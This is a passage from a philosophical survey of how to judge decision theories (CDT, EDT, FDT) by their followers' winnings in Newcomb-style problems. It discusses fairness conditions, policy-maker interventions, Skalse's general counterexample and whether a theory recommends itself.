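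But we can't tell from the experiments which of them measures rationality. Causalists and evidentialists who score acts still disagree about what to control for, just as they disagreed about which people had faced the same choice. Greene argues for scoring theories because it would be odd if being rational still held someone back once we had removed differences in ability, belief and luck. Causalists can reply that a player who finds an empty box has been unlucky, at least from the player's position when choosing. Greene also says that decision theories are the proper thing to vary, but a causalist would deny this.

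### Dispositions worth having

Other philosophers had scored whole decision theories before. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) proposes that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as they would with any other. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) offers a more cautious principle, that if we expect people who use one decision theory to be generally richer than people who use another, we have a prima facie reason to favour the first.

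Gauthier's principle compares how the same person would have fared with different dispositions, while Meacham's compares two groups of people. Suppose that in Bluecomb, where the million depends on eye colour, blue-eyed people happen to prefer EDT. On a literal reading of Meacham's principle, their wealth is a weak reason to favour EDT, which we would discard once we knew that the million depended on eye colour. On Gauthier's principle, their wealth is no reason to favour EDT, because the million would have been there whatever their disposition.

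Meacham doesn't think his principle settles the matter in favour of EDT. People who follow EDT do better in Newcomb's problem, but they lose money in Arntzenius's baseball bets, where a predictor tells people in advance whether they will win. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had suggested that we shouldn't hold a bad result against a theory if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves to a future course of action. This would excuse EDT's losses at baseball, since a bettor who could bind himself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing from the predictor. But it wouldn't excuse all of CDT's losses in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor made its forecast before the player was born, a causalist who could bind herself would still see no way to influence it, and would still usually leave with $1,000. Meacham rejects the suggestion, however, and without it the baseball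 case counts against EDT much as Newcomb's problem counts against CDT.

A principle like Gauthier's also needs a time at which to evaluate a disposition. Greene draws from Gauthier's work the general principle that you should do something now if it was part of the best plan you could have followed from some earlier time. In Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, a psychologist makes his prediction on Friday and offers the $1,000 on Monday. On Thursday, the best plan is to refuse the money, because a person with that plan will probably have a million dollars in the bank by Monday. By Saturday, after the prediction has been made, the best plan is to accept it. The principle therefore supports either refusing or accepting the money on Monday, depending on the day from which the plans are evaluated.

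In Edward McClennen's theory of "resolute choice", the relevant time is when a person actually resolved what to do. Someone who heard about the psychologist on Thursday and resolved to refuse the money should refuse it on Monday. But the usual player of Newcomb's problem learns about the prediction too late to resolve anything, so resolute choice recommends the same act to that player as CDT does.

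Meacham goes back further. In what he calls "cohesive" decision theory, people follow the strategy they would have chosen for themselves on the basis of their initial credences, before they had any evidence. He leaves open whether to evaluate strategies causally or evidentially. Greene argues that the evidential version gives the wrong advice about smoking, and that the causal version has trouble with time. A person with no evidence doesn't know whether the psychologist has already made his prediction. Let q be their credence that he hasn't, and suppose he is nearly infallible. If the prediction is still to come, a one-boxing strategy is better by $999,000, and if it is already made, a two-boxing strategy is better by $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the advantage when

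q × $999,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

which means when q is greater than 0.001. It's hard to see what credence a person without any evidence should have about the date. Greene also points out that we could push q below the threshold by placing the prediction nearer to the start of the period in which the person might be living. The advice would then switch to two-boxing, even though a person who held a one-boxing theory before the prediction would still get rich.

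Even if we could settle the date, we would still need a reason to think that a good disposition produces rational acts. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a common background assumption among the forum's users. Schwarz's blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* starts from the opposite view, that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. He describes this view as standard lore in decision theory and gives blackmail as one example.

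Suppose a man has a secret that would cost him $50,000 if it came out, and blackmailers demand $10,000 for their silence. If he is known for never paying, they will nearly always leave him alone, so the disposition to refuse is well worth having. One day a careless blackmailer writes to him anyway. If he pays he loses $10,000, and if he refuses he loses $50,000. Someone who scores dispositions can say he should refuse, because the best disposition requires it. Someone who scores acts will say that he was lucky to have had the disposition until now, but that he should pay, because refusing would cost him $40,000 more. They agree about how much money the disposition has saved him and how much it will cost him today, so more facts about his finances wouldn't settle their disagreement.

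### Imposing a theory on everybody

Most of these proposals leave it unclear what to calculate. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often declare one theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. He borrows his method from the statistics of cause and effect. Each variable in a problem has an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes and a random term. To find the effect of changing a variable, we replace its equation with the new value and recalculate everything that depends on it.

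Sjölander treats a person's decision theory as one of these variables. He imagines a policy-maker who can decide, through education or regulation, how a whole population makes its choices. The policy-maker should ask which theory would make people best off on average. U(d) is the utility a person would get if the policy-maker imposed decision theory d on everyone, and the theory's score is the population average, E(U(d)).

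In Newcomb's problem, let x be the $1,000 and z the $1,000,000. Let A be 1 if a person takes both boxes and 0 if they take one, and let Y be 1 if the predictor expects them to take both and 0 otherwise. Their winnings are xA + z(1 − Y), so the score of a theory is

E(U(d)) = x · P(A(d) = 1) + z · (1 − P(Y(d) = 1))

where A(d) and Y(d) are the act and the prediction that would result from imposing d. CDT's followers take both boxes. EDT's followers take one, provided the correlation between acts and predictions is strong enough. The scores are then

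EDT: z · (1 − P(Y(EDT) = 1))

CDT: x + z · (1 − P(Y(CDT) = 1))

Let Δ be P(Y(CDT) = 1) − P(Y(EDT) = 1). This is how much more often the predictor would expect two-boxing if the policy-maker imposed CDT rather than EDT. CDT's expected payoff exceeds EDT's by x − zΔ, so CDT does better when Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual payoffs.

If the predictor would be right 99% of the time whichever theory the policy-maker imposed, it would expect two-boxing from 1% of the population under EDT and 99% under CDT, and Δ would be 0.98. At the other extreme, the policy might make no difference to the predictions. Suppose the predictor expects half the population to take both boxes in either case:

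| | Average under EDT | Average under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0.98 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Δ = 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Δ can be 0 even if the predictor is accurate. Suppose half the population follows EDT and half follows CDT, and the predictor works entirely from birth records, which happen to be enough for it to be right about 99% of each group. One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, as in the usual story. But if the policy-maker converts everyone to EDT through a new school curriculum, their birth records don't change, so the former two-boxers each lose $1,000 and nobody gains anything. For Δ to be large, the predictor must use something that a person's decision theory affects. Sjölander suggests eye movements, body language and neural activity.

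Past players' winnings therefore aren't enough to determine which theory scores better. We also need to know how the predictor makes its predictions, and most descriptions of Newcomb's problem leave this out.

Sjölander proves a more general result that favours CDT. If people have whatever correct beliefs their theory requires, and a theory affects how well they do only through their acts, then CDT scores at least as high as EDT or any other theory that recommends the same act to everyone. His own proposal, "personal decision theory", scores highest. It tells people to maximise their own utility rather than the average utility in their population. If smoking would make 60% of people happier and 40% less happy, then on his account CDT's followers all smoke, while followers of personal decision theory smoke only if they are in the 60%. The result doesn't cover Newcomb's problem when the predictor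 can detect a person's theory, because the theory then affects the payout through the prediction as well as through the act.

The best theory to impose might also be one that neither camp defends. Sjölander allows for theories that tell people to choose at random. Suppose the predictor forecasts whichever act is more likely. People following a theory that has them take both boxes 49% of the time would get a full box every time, plus an extra $1,000 in nearly half of the rounds. They would average $1,000,490, compared with $1,000,000 for EDT and $1,000 for CDT.

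### The policy-maker and the player

This measure is closer to neutral than it may look. Sjölander intervenes to change which theory people follow, whereas an evidentialist might prefer to look at the people who already follow each theory. In the birth-record case, the two methods give opposite rankings. People who already follow EDT are far richer than people who already follow CDT, but imposing EDT on everyone would yield $1,000 less per person than imposing CDT. CDT and EDT disagree about acts in the same way, so it might seem that the same dispute now applies to theories instead of acts.

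An evidentialist policy-maker could accept Sjölander's figures, though. Her decision to impose EDT would tell her nothing about the birth records, unless the predictor had foreseen that decision as well. She would therefore expect $500,000 a head on learning that she had imposed EDT, and $501,000 on learning that she had imposed CDT. A causalist policy-maker would get the same figures. If Δ were 0.98, the causalist would impose a one-boxing theory, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill nearly all of the boxes. The two camps can agree about what the policy-maker should do in both cases, and can see this before they calculate any scores.

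They still disagree about whether a player should follow the theory that a policy-maker should impose. The player isn't setting a curriculum, and any effect the curriculum has is already fixed by the time she sees the boxes. A causalist can support teaching one-boxing in every school and still think that pupils make a mistake when they leave the $1,000 behind. Sjölander says the right measure depends on the perspective one adopts, and he doesn't expect everyone to accept his framework.

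An evidentialist can also object to the case where Δ is 0. Sjölander assumes that people who follow EDT judge each act by its average winnings in the population. He sees a "touch of circularity" in this, because those averages exist only once people have acted. He replies that people form their beliefs first, the beliefs help to cause their acts, and the averages may then match the beliefs. But if everyone now follows EDT and takes one box, there are no two-boxers left to average. The players must be relying on figures from before the reform, when taking one box was good evidence of having the right birth record. Someone who knows that the policy-maker converted everybody should see that taking one box is no longer good evidence of this, and EDT would then advise her to take both boxes. EDT loses the $1,000 here because its followers are given out-of-date statistics.

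Δ also depends on when the policy takes effect. In Joyce's version of the problem, lessons at school would affect the prediction the psychologist makes on Friday. Lessons that began on Saturday would come too late to affect it, so Δ would be 0 and CDT would score better. The psychologist and the payoffs are the same in both cases, and the problem doesn't specify which start date to use.

Greene's rule is that the experiment starts when the person can first adopt a decision theory, so that it includes every effect the theory could have. If the predictor made its forecast before the person was born, their theory can't influence it. Greene says that comparing winnings in that case tests whatever produced the person, not how rationally the person decides. By his rule, the only relevant effect of a two-boxing theory in this version is to make its user $1,000 richer. FDT would still recommend one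 box, as long as the predictor worked by modelling the person's decision procedure. Meacham took the same case to show that even causalists who could bind themselves would foreseeably end up poor. People who all want to score whole theories can thus disagree about whether to one-box, because they start the experiment at different times.

### Oesterheld's claim

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog post, lists eight things someone might mean by saying that one decision theory does better than another. One is that people would do better by following it if a miracle overrode their nature at the moment of choice. CDT does better on this measure, because the predictor couldn't have foreseen the miracle. Another is that the people who actually choose as the theory advises do better, and on this measure EDT wins. Other measures concern the people who adopt each theory, the programmers who build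 it into software, and the programmers who believe in it. The post concludes that no fact settles which theory is best. It compares the dispute to an argument over the best programming language, and holds that nothing is left to argue about once we say precisely what we want from a theory.

The post also questions whether we can rely on our ordinary idea of a choice here. A person falling from the Empire State Building would do well by following "Floating Decision Theory", on which people should float to the ground, but this hardly counts in the theory's favour. If a predictor is certain to be right, doing anything other than what it predicted is as physically impossible as floating. One reader replied that a person who had the option of floating should take it, and that a theory isn't defective because the option never comes up. Another compared decision theory to the study of materials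 before modern chemistry. People then had several useful ways of describing materials and might have thought that none was best, until chemists found one that was far more accurate and useful than the rest. A third reader answered that this comparison suits people who want to build useful agents, but that most arguments about decision theory seem to be about what is really rational.

Caspar Oesterheld makes a less sweeping claim in a post called *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* He points out that there is no agreed way to tell which of two theories does better, even in a single problem, and thinks that settling on a measure is probably about as hard as settling on a decision theory. He calls this problem "decision theory-complete", after a term in computer science for problems so closely related that an efficient solution to one would give an efficient solution to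 them all. He thinks it is fairly easy to derive a plausible theory from a plausible measure, and vice versa. If he is right, one of the theories may still be correct, but people can't expect to find it by agreeing on a measure first, because that is probably no easier.

Greene's experiments fit this description well. Holding the prediction fixed leads to CDT, recording average winnings leads to EDT, and changing theories before the prediction leads to something close to FDT. Sjölander's measure fits less neatly, because both camps can accept it as a guide for policy-makers. But anyone who uses it to judge what a player should do has to give causalists who score acts a reason why the player should follow the theory the policy-maker prefers.

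Running a tournament would not avoid the problem. Suppose programs that followed CDT, EDT and FDT played many different games and the richest program won, much as strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma competed in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments. The organisers would have to install the theories before the games began, so they would be scoring theories rather than acts. They could also choose the winner by choosing how often each game came up. With a 99% accurate predictor that could examine the programs, EDT would on average earn $979,000 more than CDT in each round of Newcomb's problem, while CDT would earn $1.40 more than EDT in each of Arntzenius's baseball bets, so one round of Newcomb's problem would outweigh nearly 700,000 baseball bets.

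## What makes a comparison between decision theories fair

The organisers of a tournament between decision theories could determine the winner by choosing the games, so they would need a rule for excluding unfair ones. For example, a game is plainly unfair if a mind reader pays a million dollars to everyone who follows EDT, and their winnings are no reason to think that EDT gives good advice. Philosophers have proposed two more general conditions for fairness. One is that players should have equal opportunities to make money. The other is that payoffs should depend on what players do or would do, whatever theory leads them to do it.

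### Equal opportunities

Wells begins with a game that has no predictor. A box contains either a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The player can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Someone who plays every month and always buys the box gains $3,000 half the time and loses $7,000 the other half, an average loss of $2,000. Someone who always takes it for free gains an average of $1,000. Wells thinks we can infer from their bank balances that the buyer is choosing badly, because both players get the cheque equally often. We can't infer this in Newcomb's problem or in Bluecomb (where the million depends on eye colour), because the richer players in those games find a million in the box far more often than the poorer ones.

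So the condition is that whatever the players can't influence should be equally favourable to all of them on average. Wells wanted a game that met this condition and in which EDT and CDT gave different advice. His "Newcomb Coin Toss" adds a predictor and a light:

1. A fair coin determines whether the box contains the cheque or the invoice.
2. A predictor forecasts whether the player will buy the box or take it for free.
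3. The predictor turns the light on if the box contains the cheque and he expects the player to take it for free. He turns it off if the box contains the invoice and he expects the player to buy it. Otherwise, he tosses a coin to decide.
4. The player either looks at the light or pays $2,000 to avoid seeing it.
5. The player either buys the box for $3,000 or takes it for free.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong. Until the player looks at the light, her choice is no evidence about what is in the box, so buying it is worth −$2,000 and taking it for free is worth $1,000.

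Now suppose she looks and the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor must have expected her to, and he only ever turns the light on for buyers when the box contains the cheque. Buying therefore means a certain gain of $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the light would have been on every time the box contained the cheque and half the time it contained the invoice, so the chance of a cheque is 2/3. Taking the box for free is then worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. Similar reasoning applies when the light is off:

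| Value according to EDT | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking at the light | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Under EDT, she should therefore buy the box whether the light is on or off, although before looking she hopes she won't. If she can foresee this, she expects to lose an average of $2,000 by looking. She pays the fee because it ensures that she will take the box for free, which reduces her average loss to $1,000. A causalist knows that buying the box would cost her $3,000 whatever is in it, so she expects to take it for free even if she looks. She therefore keeps the $2,000 fee and gains an average of $1,000 a month.

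Wells shows that the advice is the same if the predictor is right 99% of the time, though with these payoffs it would change below about 97% accuracy. Since both players get the cheque in half of their games, Wells concludes that the evidentialist is poorer because EDT gives bad advice. He thinks the case is compatible with Lewis's proof that nobody can reverse Newcomb's problem, because the case doesn't involve a large reward for any one choice.

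An evidentialist might complain that she loses only because she can't bind herself. If she could commit in advance to looking at the light and then taking the box for free, EDT would tell her to do so, and she would end up as rich as the causalist. Wells replies that the causalist can't bind herself either, so this can't explain why the causalist does better. He would excuse a theory for a bad result that every theory needs binding to avoid, but CDT avoids this one without binding.

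### What the players expect of themselves

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, defends EDT against Wells. He denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which evidentialists have the same opportunities as causalists but end up poorer. He argues that Wells's example can yield four different decision problems, and that in each of them EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's, though they typically have better opportunities. He also offers a case in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists but end up worse off.

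Weatherson reads Ahmed as objecting that the players aren't in equivalent situations when they decide whether to pay the fee. The evidentialist knows that she will use EDT at the next stage, and the causalist knows that she will use CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed that this difference means the two players face different problems.

The arithmetic gives the objection some support. Let p be the player's credence that she would buy the box after looking at the light. Looking is then worth $1,000 − p × $3,000, and paying the fee is worth −$1,000. Both theories recommend paying when p is greater than 2/3, so they agree about the fee whenever the players have the same p. A causalist who expected to become an evidentialist before the next stage would also pay.

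They do disagree about what to do after looking, but there the evidentialist can point to the winnings. Among people who see the light on, buyers gain $3,000 and those who take the box for free gain an average of $2,667. Among people who see it off, buyers lose an average of $3,667 and the others lose $4,000. Buyers do better in both groups but worse overall, because they see the light on only a quarter of the time, while the others see it on three-quarters of the time. Whether buying looks like a mistake depends on whether we compare people who saw the same light or people who had the same thing in the box. Evidentialists and causalists disagree in the same way about how to group the players of Newcomb's problem.

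Wells could answer that the evidentialist expects to buy the box only because EDT will tell her to. On this view, her low opinion of her future choices is part of what is wrong with her theory, and we shouldn't adjust for it as if it were bad luck. Weatherson instead points out that in Newcomb's problem, a causalist expects to find the opaque box empty and an evidentialist expects to find it full. If it is unfair to compare people who expect different things of themselves, it is also unfair to compare one-boxers with two-boxers, which is the comparison evidentialists most want to make when they argue from riches.

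### Paying for better news

The $2,000 that the evidentialist pays in Newcomb Coin Toss at least stops her making a choice that she would regret, whereas Isaacs and Levinstein's prisoner, John, pays and gets only better news.

John's captors toss a fair coin. They will let him go if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before telling him the result, they show him a light twice. Each time, the light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Otherwise, it is green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will also be red. His captors erase his memory after each showing. John is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red, and he is looking at a red light now.

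If John pays, he is someone who creates extra red lights, so the light in front of him is a weaker sign of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate the difference in a version where a second coin makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim. Suppose John is looking at a dim red light:

| | Chance that John sees a dim red light | Chance that he sees one and the coin landed tails | Credence in torture on seeing one |
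|---|---|---|---|
| John pays | 0.545 | 0.4725 | 0.867 |
| John doesn't pay | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

Paying is therefore good news, and EDT recommends it if John cares enough about avoiding torture relative to losing a dollar. But paying has no effect on the coin, and his captors will torture him in half of all cases whatever he does, so CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar.

The second coin deals with an objection about self-locating belief. Some philosophers think John should learn from seeing a red light only that he sees red at least once. If the lights didn't vary in brightness, his credence in torture would then be about 0.84 whether he paid or not, and EDT wouldn't recommend paying. When one light is bright and the other dim, John never has the same experience twice, and Isaacs and Levinstein say all the major views about self-locating belief then support their figures.

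This comparison easily satisfies Wells's condition, because there is no predictor and the coin toss works the same way for everybody. An evidentialist could still argue for paying by counting red lights, because torture follows 87% of the red lights that payers see and 90% of those that other people see. Counting red lights instead of people is a bit like counting Beauty's wakings instead of coin tosses. But John wants to avoid torture, and seeing more red lights doesn't reduce it.

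Isaacs and Levinstein think any sensible theory will look best by its own standard, and they don't claim to have found a measure that every theory would accept. In their view, the strongest argument against a theory is therefore one that makes its standard seem foolish. A committed evidentialist can insist that John should pay. But a person can think he shouldn't without having already decided to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since followers of FDT take one box there and refuse to pay in John's case.

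### What counts as an opportunity

It is harder to say whether people have equal opportunities when a predictor is involved. Wells follows Lewis in treating a player's circumstances as the things she can't causally influence. Ahmed uses a story about Jones, a voter with Black's chip in his brain, to challenge the idea that a two-boxer who finds an empty box never had an opportunity to get the million.

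Ahmed's argument depends on distinguishing two meanings of "opportunity". In the causal sense, people have an opportunity to do something if one of their options would have led to it, holding fixed everything that their choice doesn't affect. Two-boxers usually have no opportunity to get the million in this sense. But Jones had an opportunity to vote for McCain. The chip hadn't detected anything and Black wasn't interfering, so if Jones had pressed the McCain button at that moment, he would have voted for McCain. Ahmed concedes that a causalist can escape the argument by sticking to the causal sense, though the causalist must then say that Black didn't change Jones's opportunities.

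In the other sense, someone can take away an opportunity by making sure that the conditions for using it are never all met, even if they never have to step in. Ahmed illustrates this with a neighbour who owns a gun in a country where the state detects and severely punishes every crime. Nothing would stop the bullet if the neighbour fired, but in this sense the state has taken away his opportunity to shoot anyone. The obstacle needn't be perfect. If Black locks Jones in a room with a combination lock that has 100 million settings, Jones might hit on the right one, but hardly anyone would say that he has an opportunity to leave. Ahmed uses this to extend his argument to predictors who occasionally make mistakes.

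Even if two-boxers lack the opportunity in the causal sense, that may not excuse them. In Frankfurt's original example, Black waits until Jones has made up his mind and forces him to change it if necessary. Jones would have ended up doing what Black wanted whatever he chose, but we still hold him responsible if he does it wholeheartedly and without interference. Ahmed also discusses William MacAskill's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the transparent box contains a stick of gum and the opaque box contains a wish that would save a million terminally ill children if the predictor expected the player to take only that box. Ahmed thinks it is reasonable to blame someone who takes both.

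Ahmed only sketches this last step. A causalist can answer that taking the gum harmed no one, because the wish was either already in the box or never going to be there. She may find this harder to say about children than about money, but her reasoning is the same in both cases. So people who agree that opportunities should be equal may still disagree about whether they are, and only causalists may have reason to accept a definition that would settle the matter.

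### A payoff that shouldn't matter

Weatherson has another reason for doubting these comparisons, which is that the winner can depend on something irrelevant. In his game, a player sees the toss of a fair coin and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin hears the announcement and guesses how it landed. The demon wants to guess correctly, while the player gets the following amounts:

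| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the game, the demon predicts what the player will announce if the coin lands heads and what they will announce if it lands tails. He is almost always right. If he expects the same announcement in both cases, hearing it gives him no information about the coin, so he guesses at random. He also guesses at random if the announcement surprises him.

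If the coin lands heads, every theory says to announce Up, which pays at least 40, while Down pays nothing. If it lands tails, the player can expect these amounts:

| After tails | Demon expected Up | Demon expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| Announce Up | 34 | 40 |
| Announce Down | 22 | 44 |

For example, if the demon expected Up and hears Up, he guesses at random, so the player gets 40 or 28, which averages 34. If he expected Down after tails but hears Up, he wrongly concludes that the coin landed heads, and the player gets 40.

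An evidentialist assumes that the demon has predicted correctly, so she compares 34 with 44 and announces Down, which reveals how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

It is less clear what a causalist should do, because the better announcement depends on what the demon expected. In Gallow's version of CDT, and in several others, the player adds up each row and chooses the one with the larger total. Up totals 74 and Down totals 66, so she always announces Up. The demon then has to guess at random, and the player gets an average of (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127. Among other causalists, Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson would follow EDT here, Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco would allow either announcement, and Joyce would let the answer depend on what the player initially thought she was going to do. Weatherson concludes that CDT is a family of theories,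 so we have to say which one we are comparing with EDT.

If we replace the 400 with an unknown amount, x, Gallow's follower gets an average of (108 + x) ÷ 4, while the evidentialist still gets 42. Gallow's theory does better if x is above 60, and EDT does better if x is below 60. But the player can get x only after heads, when both theories recommend Up as long as x is positive. The theories disagree only about what to do after tails. So which theory does better depends on a payoff that is irrelevant to their disagreement.

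Weatherson thinks this shows that arguments from riches prove too much. They support EDT over Gallow's theory in Newcomb's problem and Gallow's theory over EDT in this game, though the result in this game depends on x. He explains that both theories evaluate a choice by what can still happen after it, whereas average winnings measure how well off a person would have been if they had adopted the theory before the coin landed. He objects that an evidentialist can't consistently choose by looking forward and then defend her theory by looking back, but he doesn't regard the game as an argument against EDT.

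This complaint doesn't apply to everyone. A player who chose her whole plan before the coin landed would have good reason to care about x. She would plan to announce Up every time if x were greater than 60, and to give the coin away if it were less. Weatherson accepts that his argument doesn't prevent defenders of theories like FDT from appealing to riches, although he thinks those theories have other problems. Defenders who make this appeal still have to say which games should count.

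### Payoffs that depend on what people do

FDT's proponents call a decision problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. By this standard, Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor responds only to what he expects people to do in it. A game that pays people for what they would do in some other problem isn't fair, since a theory might lose money in the game because it gives the right advice in the other problem. FDT's proponents accept that no theory can do best in every game anyone could invent. They hope that one theory can match or beat its rivals in every fair one, and say they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

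Greene's rule against payoffs that depend on a player's theory is similar. He calls an experiment "theory-extensional" if its rewards and punishments make no essential reference to the player's theory. He compares breaking this rule to testing a flu treatment by poisoning everyone who receives it. The treatment would do worse than a placebo, but this wouldn't show that it was ineffective against flu. Greene also counts Newcomb's problem as theory-extensional, but unlike FDT's proponents, he suspects that no theory does best in every theory-extensional experiment.

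Like equal opportunity, this condition excludes Bluecomb. But the two conditions differ on Newcomb's problem, which Wells considers unfair. A causalist can also question whether Newcomb's problem satisfies the condition proposed by FDT's proponents, because the number of boxes a person takes has no effect on whether the million is there. To count the problem as fair, we have to let payoffs depend on what people would do as well as on what they do. This is natural for someone who wants to score dispositions or whole theories, but a causalist who scores acts has no particular reason to allow it.

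FDT's proponents raise a further difficulty with the definition. Suppose someone has a copy of an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The agent will always lose, while followers of other theories may win. The game is clearly rigged, but it seems fair by the definition because the punishment depends only on what people choose. FDT's proponents suggest comparing how the FDT agent does in this game with how a causalist does in a game that punishes people for choosing as a causalist would. But they don't know a general way to find the matching game for another theory, or whether there always is one.

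### A game that any theory loses

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes a way to construct such a game for any theory at all. Call the theory X. The player can take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The person who sets up the game works out what X recommends in it. If X permits taking the opaque box, they leave it empty, and if X forbids it, they put in $2,000. The player knows these rules. Whatever X recommends, some other theory, Y, does better:

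| X permits | Opaque box contains | Follower of X gets | Y recommends | Follower of Y gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | Nothing | Transparent box | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $1,000 or nothing | Transparent box | $1,000 |

In the last row, a follower of X might do as well as a follower of Y, but only by happening to choose the right box. X can't avoid the problem by recommending a random choice, because this would still permit taking the opaque box. Adding a special rule to X for this game wouldn't help either, because the result would be a new theory, and someone could construct another game for it in the same way. There is also a game that Y loses, so the argument doesn't favour Y in general.

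It is hard to find a principle that excludes Skalse's game. The player can win it, and the person who sets it up doesn't need to know which theory the player uses. Any two people who take the same box get the same amount. The game doesn't need a predictor, only someone who can work out what X recommends, which X's followers must be able to do anyway. Since the opaque box has the same contents for everybody, followers of X can't complain that followers of Y had better opportunities. The game seems to meet both conditions of fairness.

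We could tighten the second condition by excluding games whose rules mention any decision theory, even if it isn't the player's own. But a predictor in Newcomb's problem might predict the player's choice by working out what the player's theory recommends. If we excluded that, we would lose a version of the problem that FDT's proponents particularly care about. We would also need to explain why predicting the same choice from the player's eye movements is fair.

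*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post about timeless decision theory (a forerunner of FDT), raises a similar worry. Suppose a predictor simulates a follower of timeless decision theory playing the same game, and puts $1 million in the opaque box if the simulated player takes only that box. The simulated player does, so the box is full for everyone. A real follower of the theory reasons the same way as the simulation and takes one box, while other players can take both and get an extra $1,000. The post's main question is whether any sense of "fair" excludes this game but includes Newcomb's problem. One-boxers who object that the predictor is rewarding irrationality would be making the same objection they reject when causalists make it about Newcomb's problem. The post also raises the question of whether predictors are more likely to present people with Newcomb's problem than with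 games like this one. If they are, people might have a practical reason to use timeless decision theory even though it sometimes loses.

### When two people face the same problem

A defender of X could also deny that followers of X and Y are facing the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three things this might mean:

- Two problems are *physically* the same if they have the same possible states and acts, and if the acts have the same consequences, with the same value to the player.
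- They are *experientially* the same if the players observe the same things before choosing.
- They are *epistemically* the same if the players assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

Followers of X and Y are in the same physical situation and have the same experiences. But if they know which theory they follow, their probabilities differ. A follower of X who considers taking the opaque box will reason that if she takes it, X must permit taking it, so the box must be empty. A follower of Y can take the same box without drawing this conclusion. If two people face the same problem only when their probabilities match, then Skalse's game doesn't show that Y does better than X in the same problem.

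This also rules out the usual comparison in Newcomb's problem, which favors one-boxers. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and each player knows which theory they follow and can work out what it recommends. Just before choosing, the evidentialist is 99% sure that the opaque box is full, and the causalist is 99% sure that it is empty. Since their probabilities differ, they face different problems, and the fact that one of them wins a million doesn't help us choose between their theories. Weatherson's game has the same difficulty. He says that the players are in the same state of mind after the coin lands tails, because they all know that they would have announced Up after heads. But if they know their own theories, the evidentialist thinks the demon probably expected Down after tails, and Gallow's follower thinks the demon probably expected Up.

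Skalse also considers defending X by saying that its followers are right to take the transparent box, even though followers of Y get more from the opaque one. If X permitted taking the opaque box, its followers would find it empty. But a follower of Y who takes $2,000 from the same opaque box doesn't seem to be making a mistake. The defense therefore implies that two people with identical boxes in front of them should act differently because they have different decision theories. Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying they face different problems.

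An evidentialist could try to save the comparison in Newcomb's problem by stipulating that the players don't know which theory they use. They could then have the same probabilities before choosing, and one-boxers would still end up richer. This stipulation is strange if the players also have unlimited thinking power, as Greene assumes. It would also leave the evidentialist worse off in Newcomb Coin Toss. If both players thought they were equally likely to buy the box or take it for free after looking at the light, neither would pay the $2,000 fee. The evidentialist would then look at the light, buy the box and lose an average of $2,000, twice as much as before, while the causalist would still gain $1,000. The evidentialist could reply that she did better than the causalists who saw the same light, but they started the game with the same beliefs as she did. To decide whether EDT had failed,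 the two sides would have to agree on whether the players faced one problem, which began before they looked, or two, the second of which began afterwards.

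## Whether a theory approves of itself and avoids predictable losses

To compare the followers of different theories, we have to show that they faced the same problem. Two other tests seem to avoid this difficulty because each involves only one person. The first is whether someone who follows a theory would choose to keep following it. The second is whether the theory ever leads her to lose money in a way she could have foreseen and avoided.

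### Using a theory to choose a theory

The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision. A person who has some idea of the problems ahead of her can use her current theory to decide which theory to apply to them. If keeping her current theory is the right choice by that theory's own standard, Skyrms calls the theory self-recommending.

Meacham turns this into an exact test. A "comprehensive strategy" specifies an act for every decision problem a person could face. We first work out which strategy a follower of the theory would carry out. Then we use the theory to rank all the strategies, as if she were choosing one with her present beliefs and values. The theory is self-recommending, from her point of view, if her own strategy is among those ranked highest.

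Some people would fail this test for reasons unrelated to their theory. For example, someone may have seen a coin land heads but know she will forget this before she can bet on it. She would prefer a rule of always betting on heads to any rule that relies on her later beliefs. Meacham excludes such people, along with those who expect their values to change and those who doubt they will stick to the theory.

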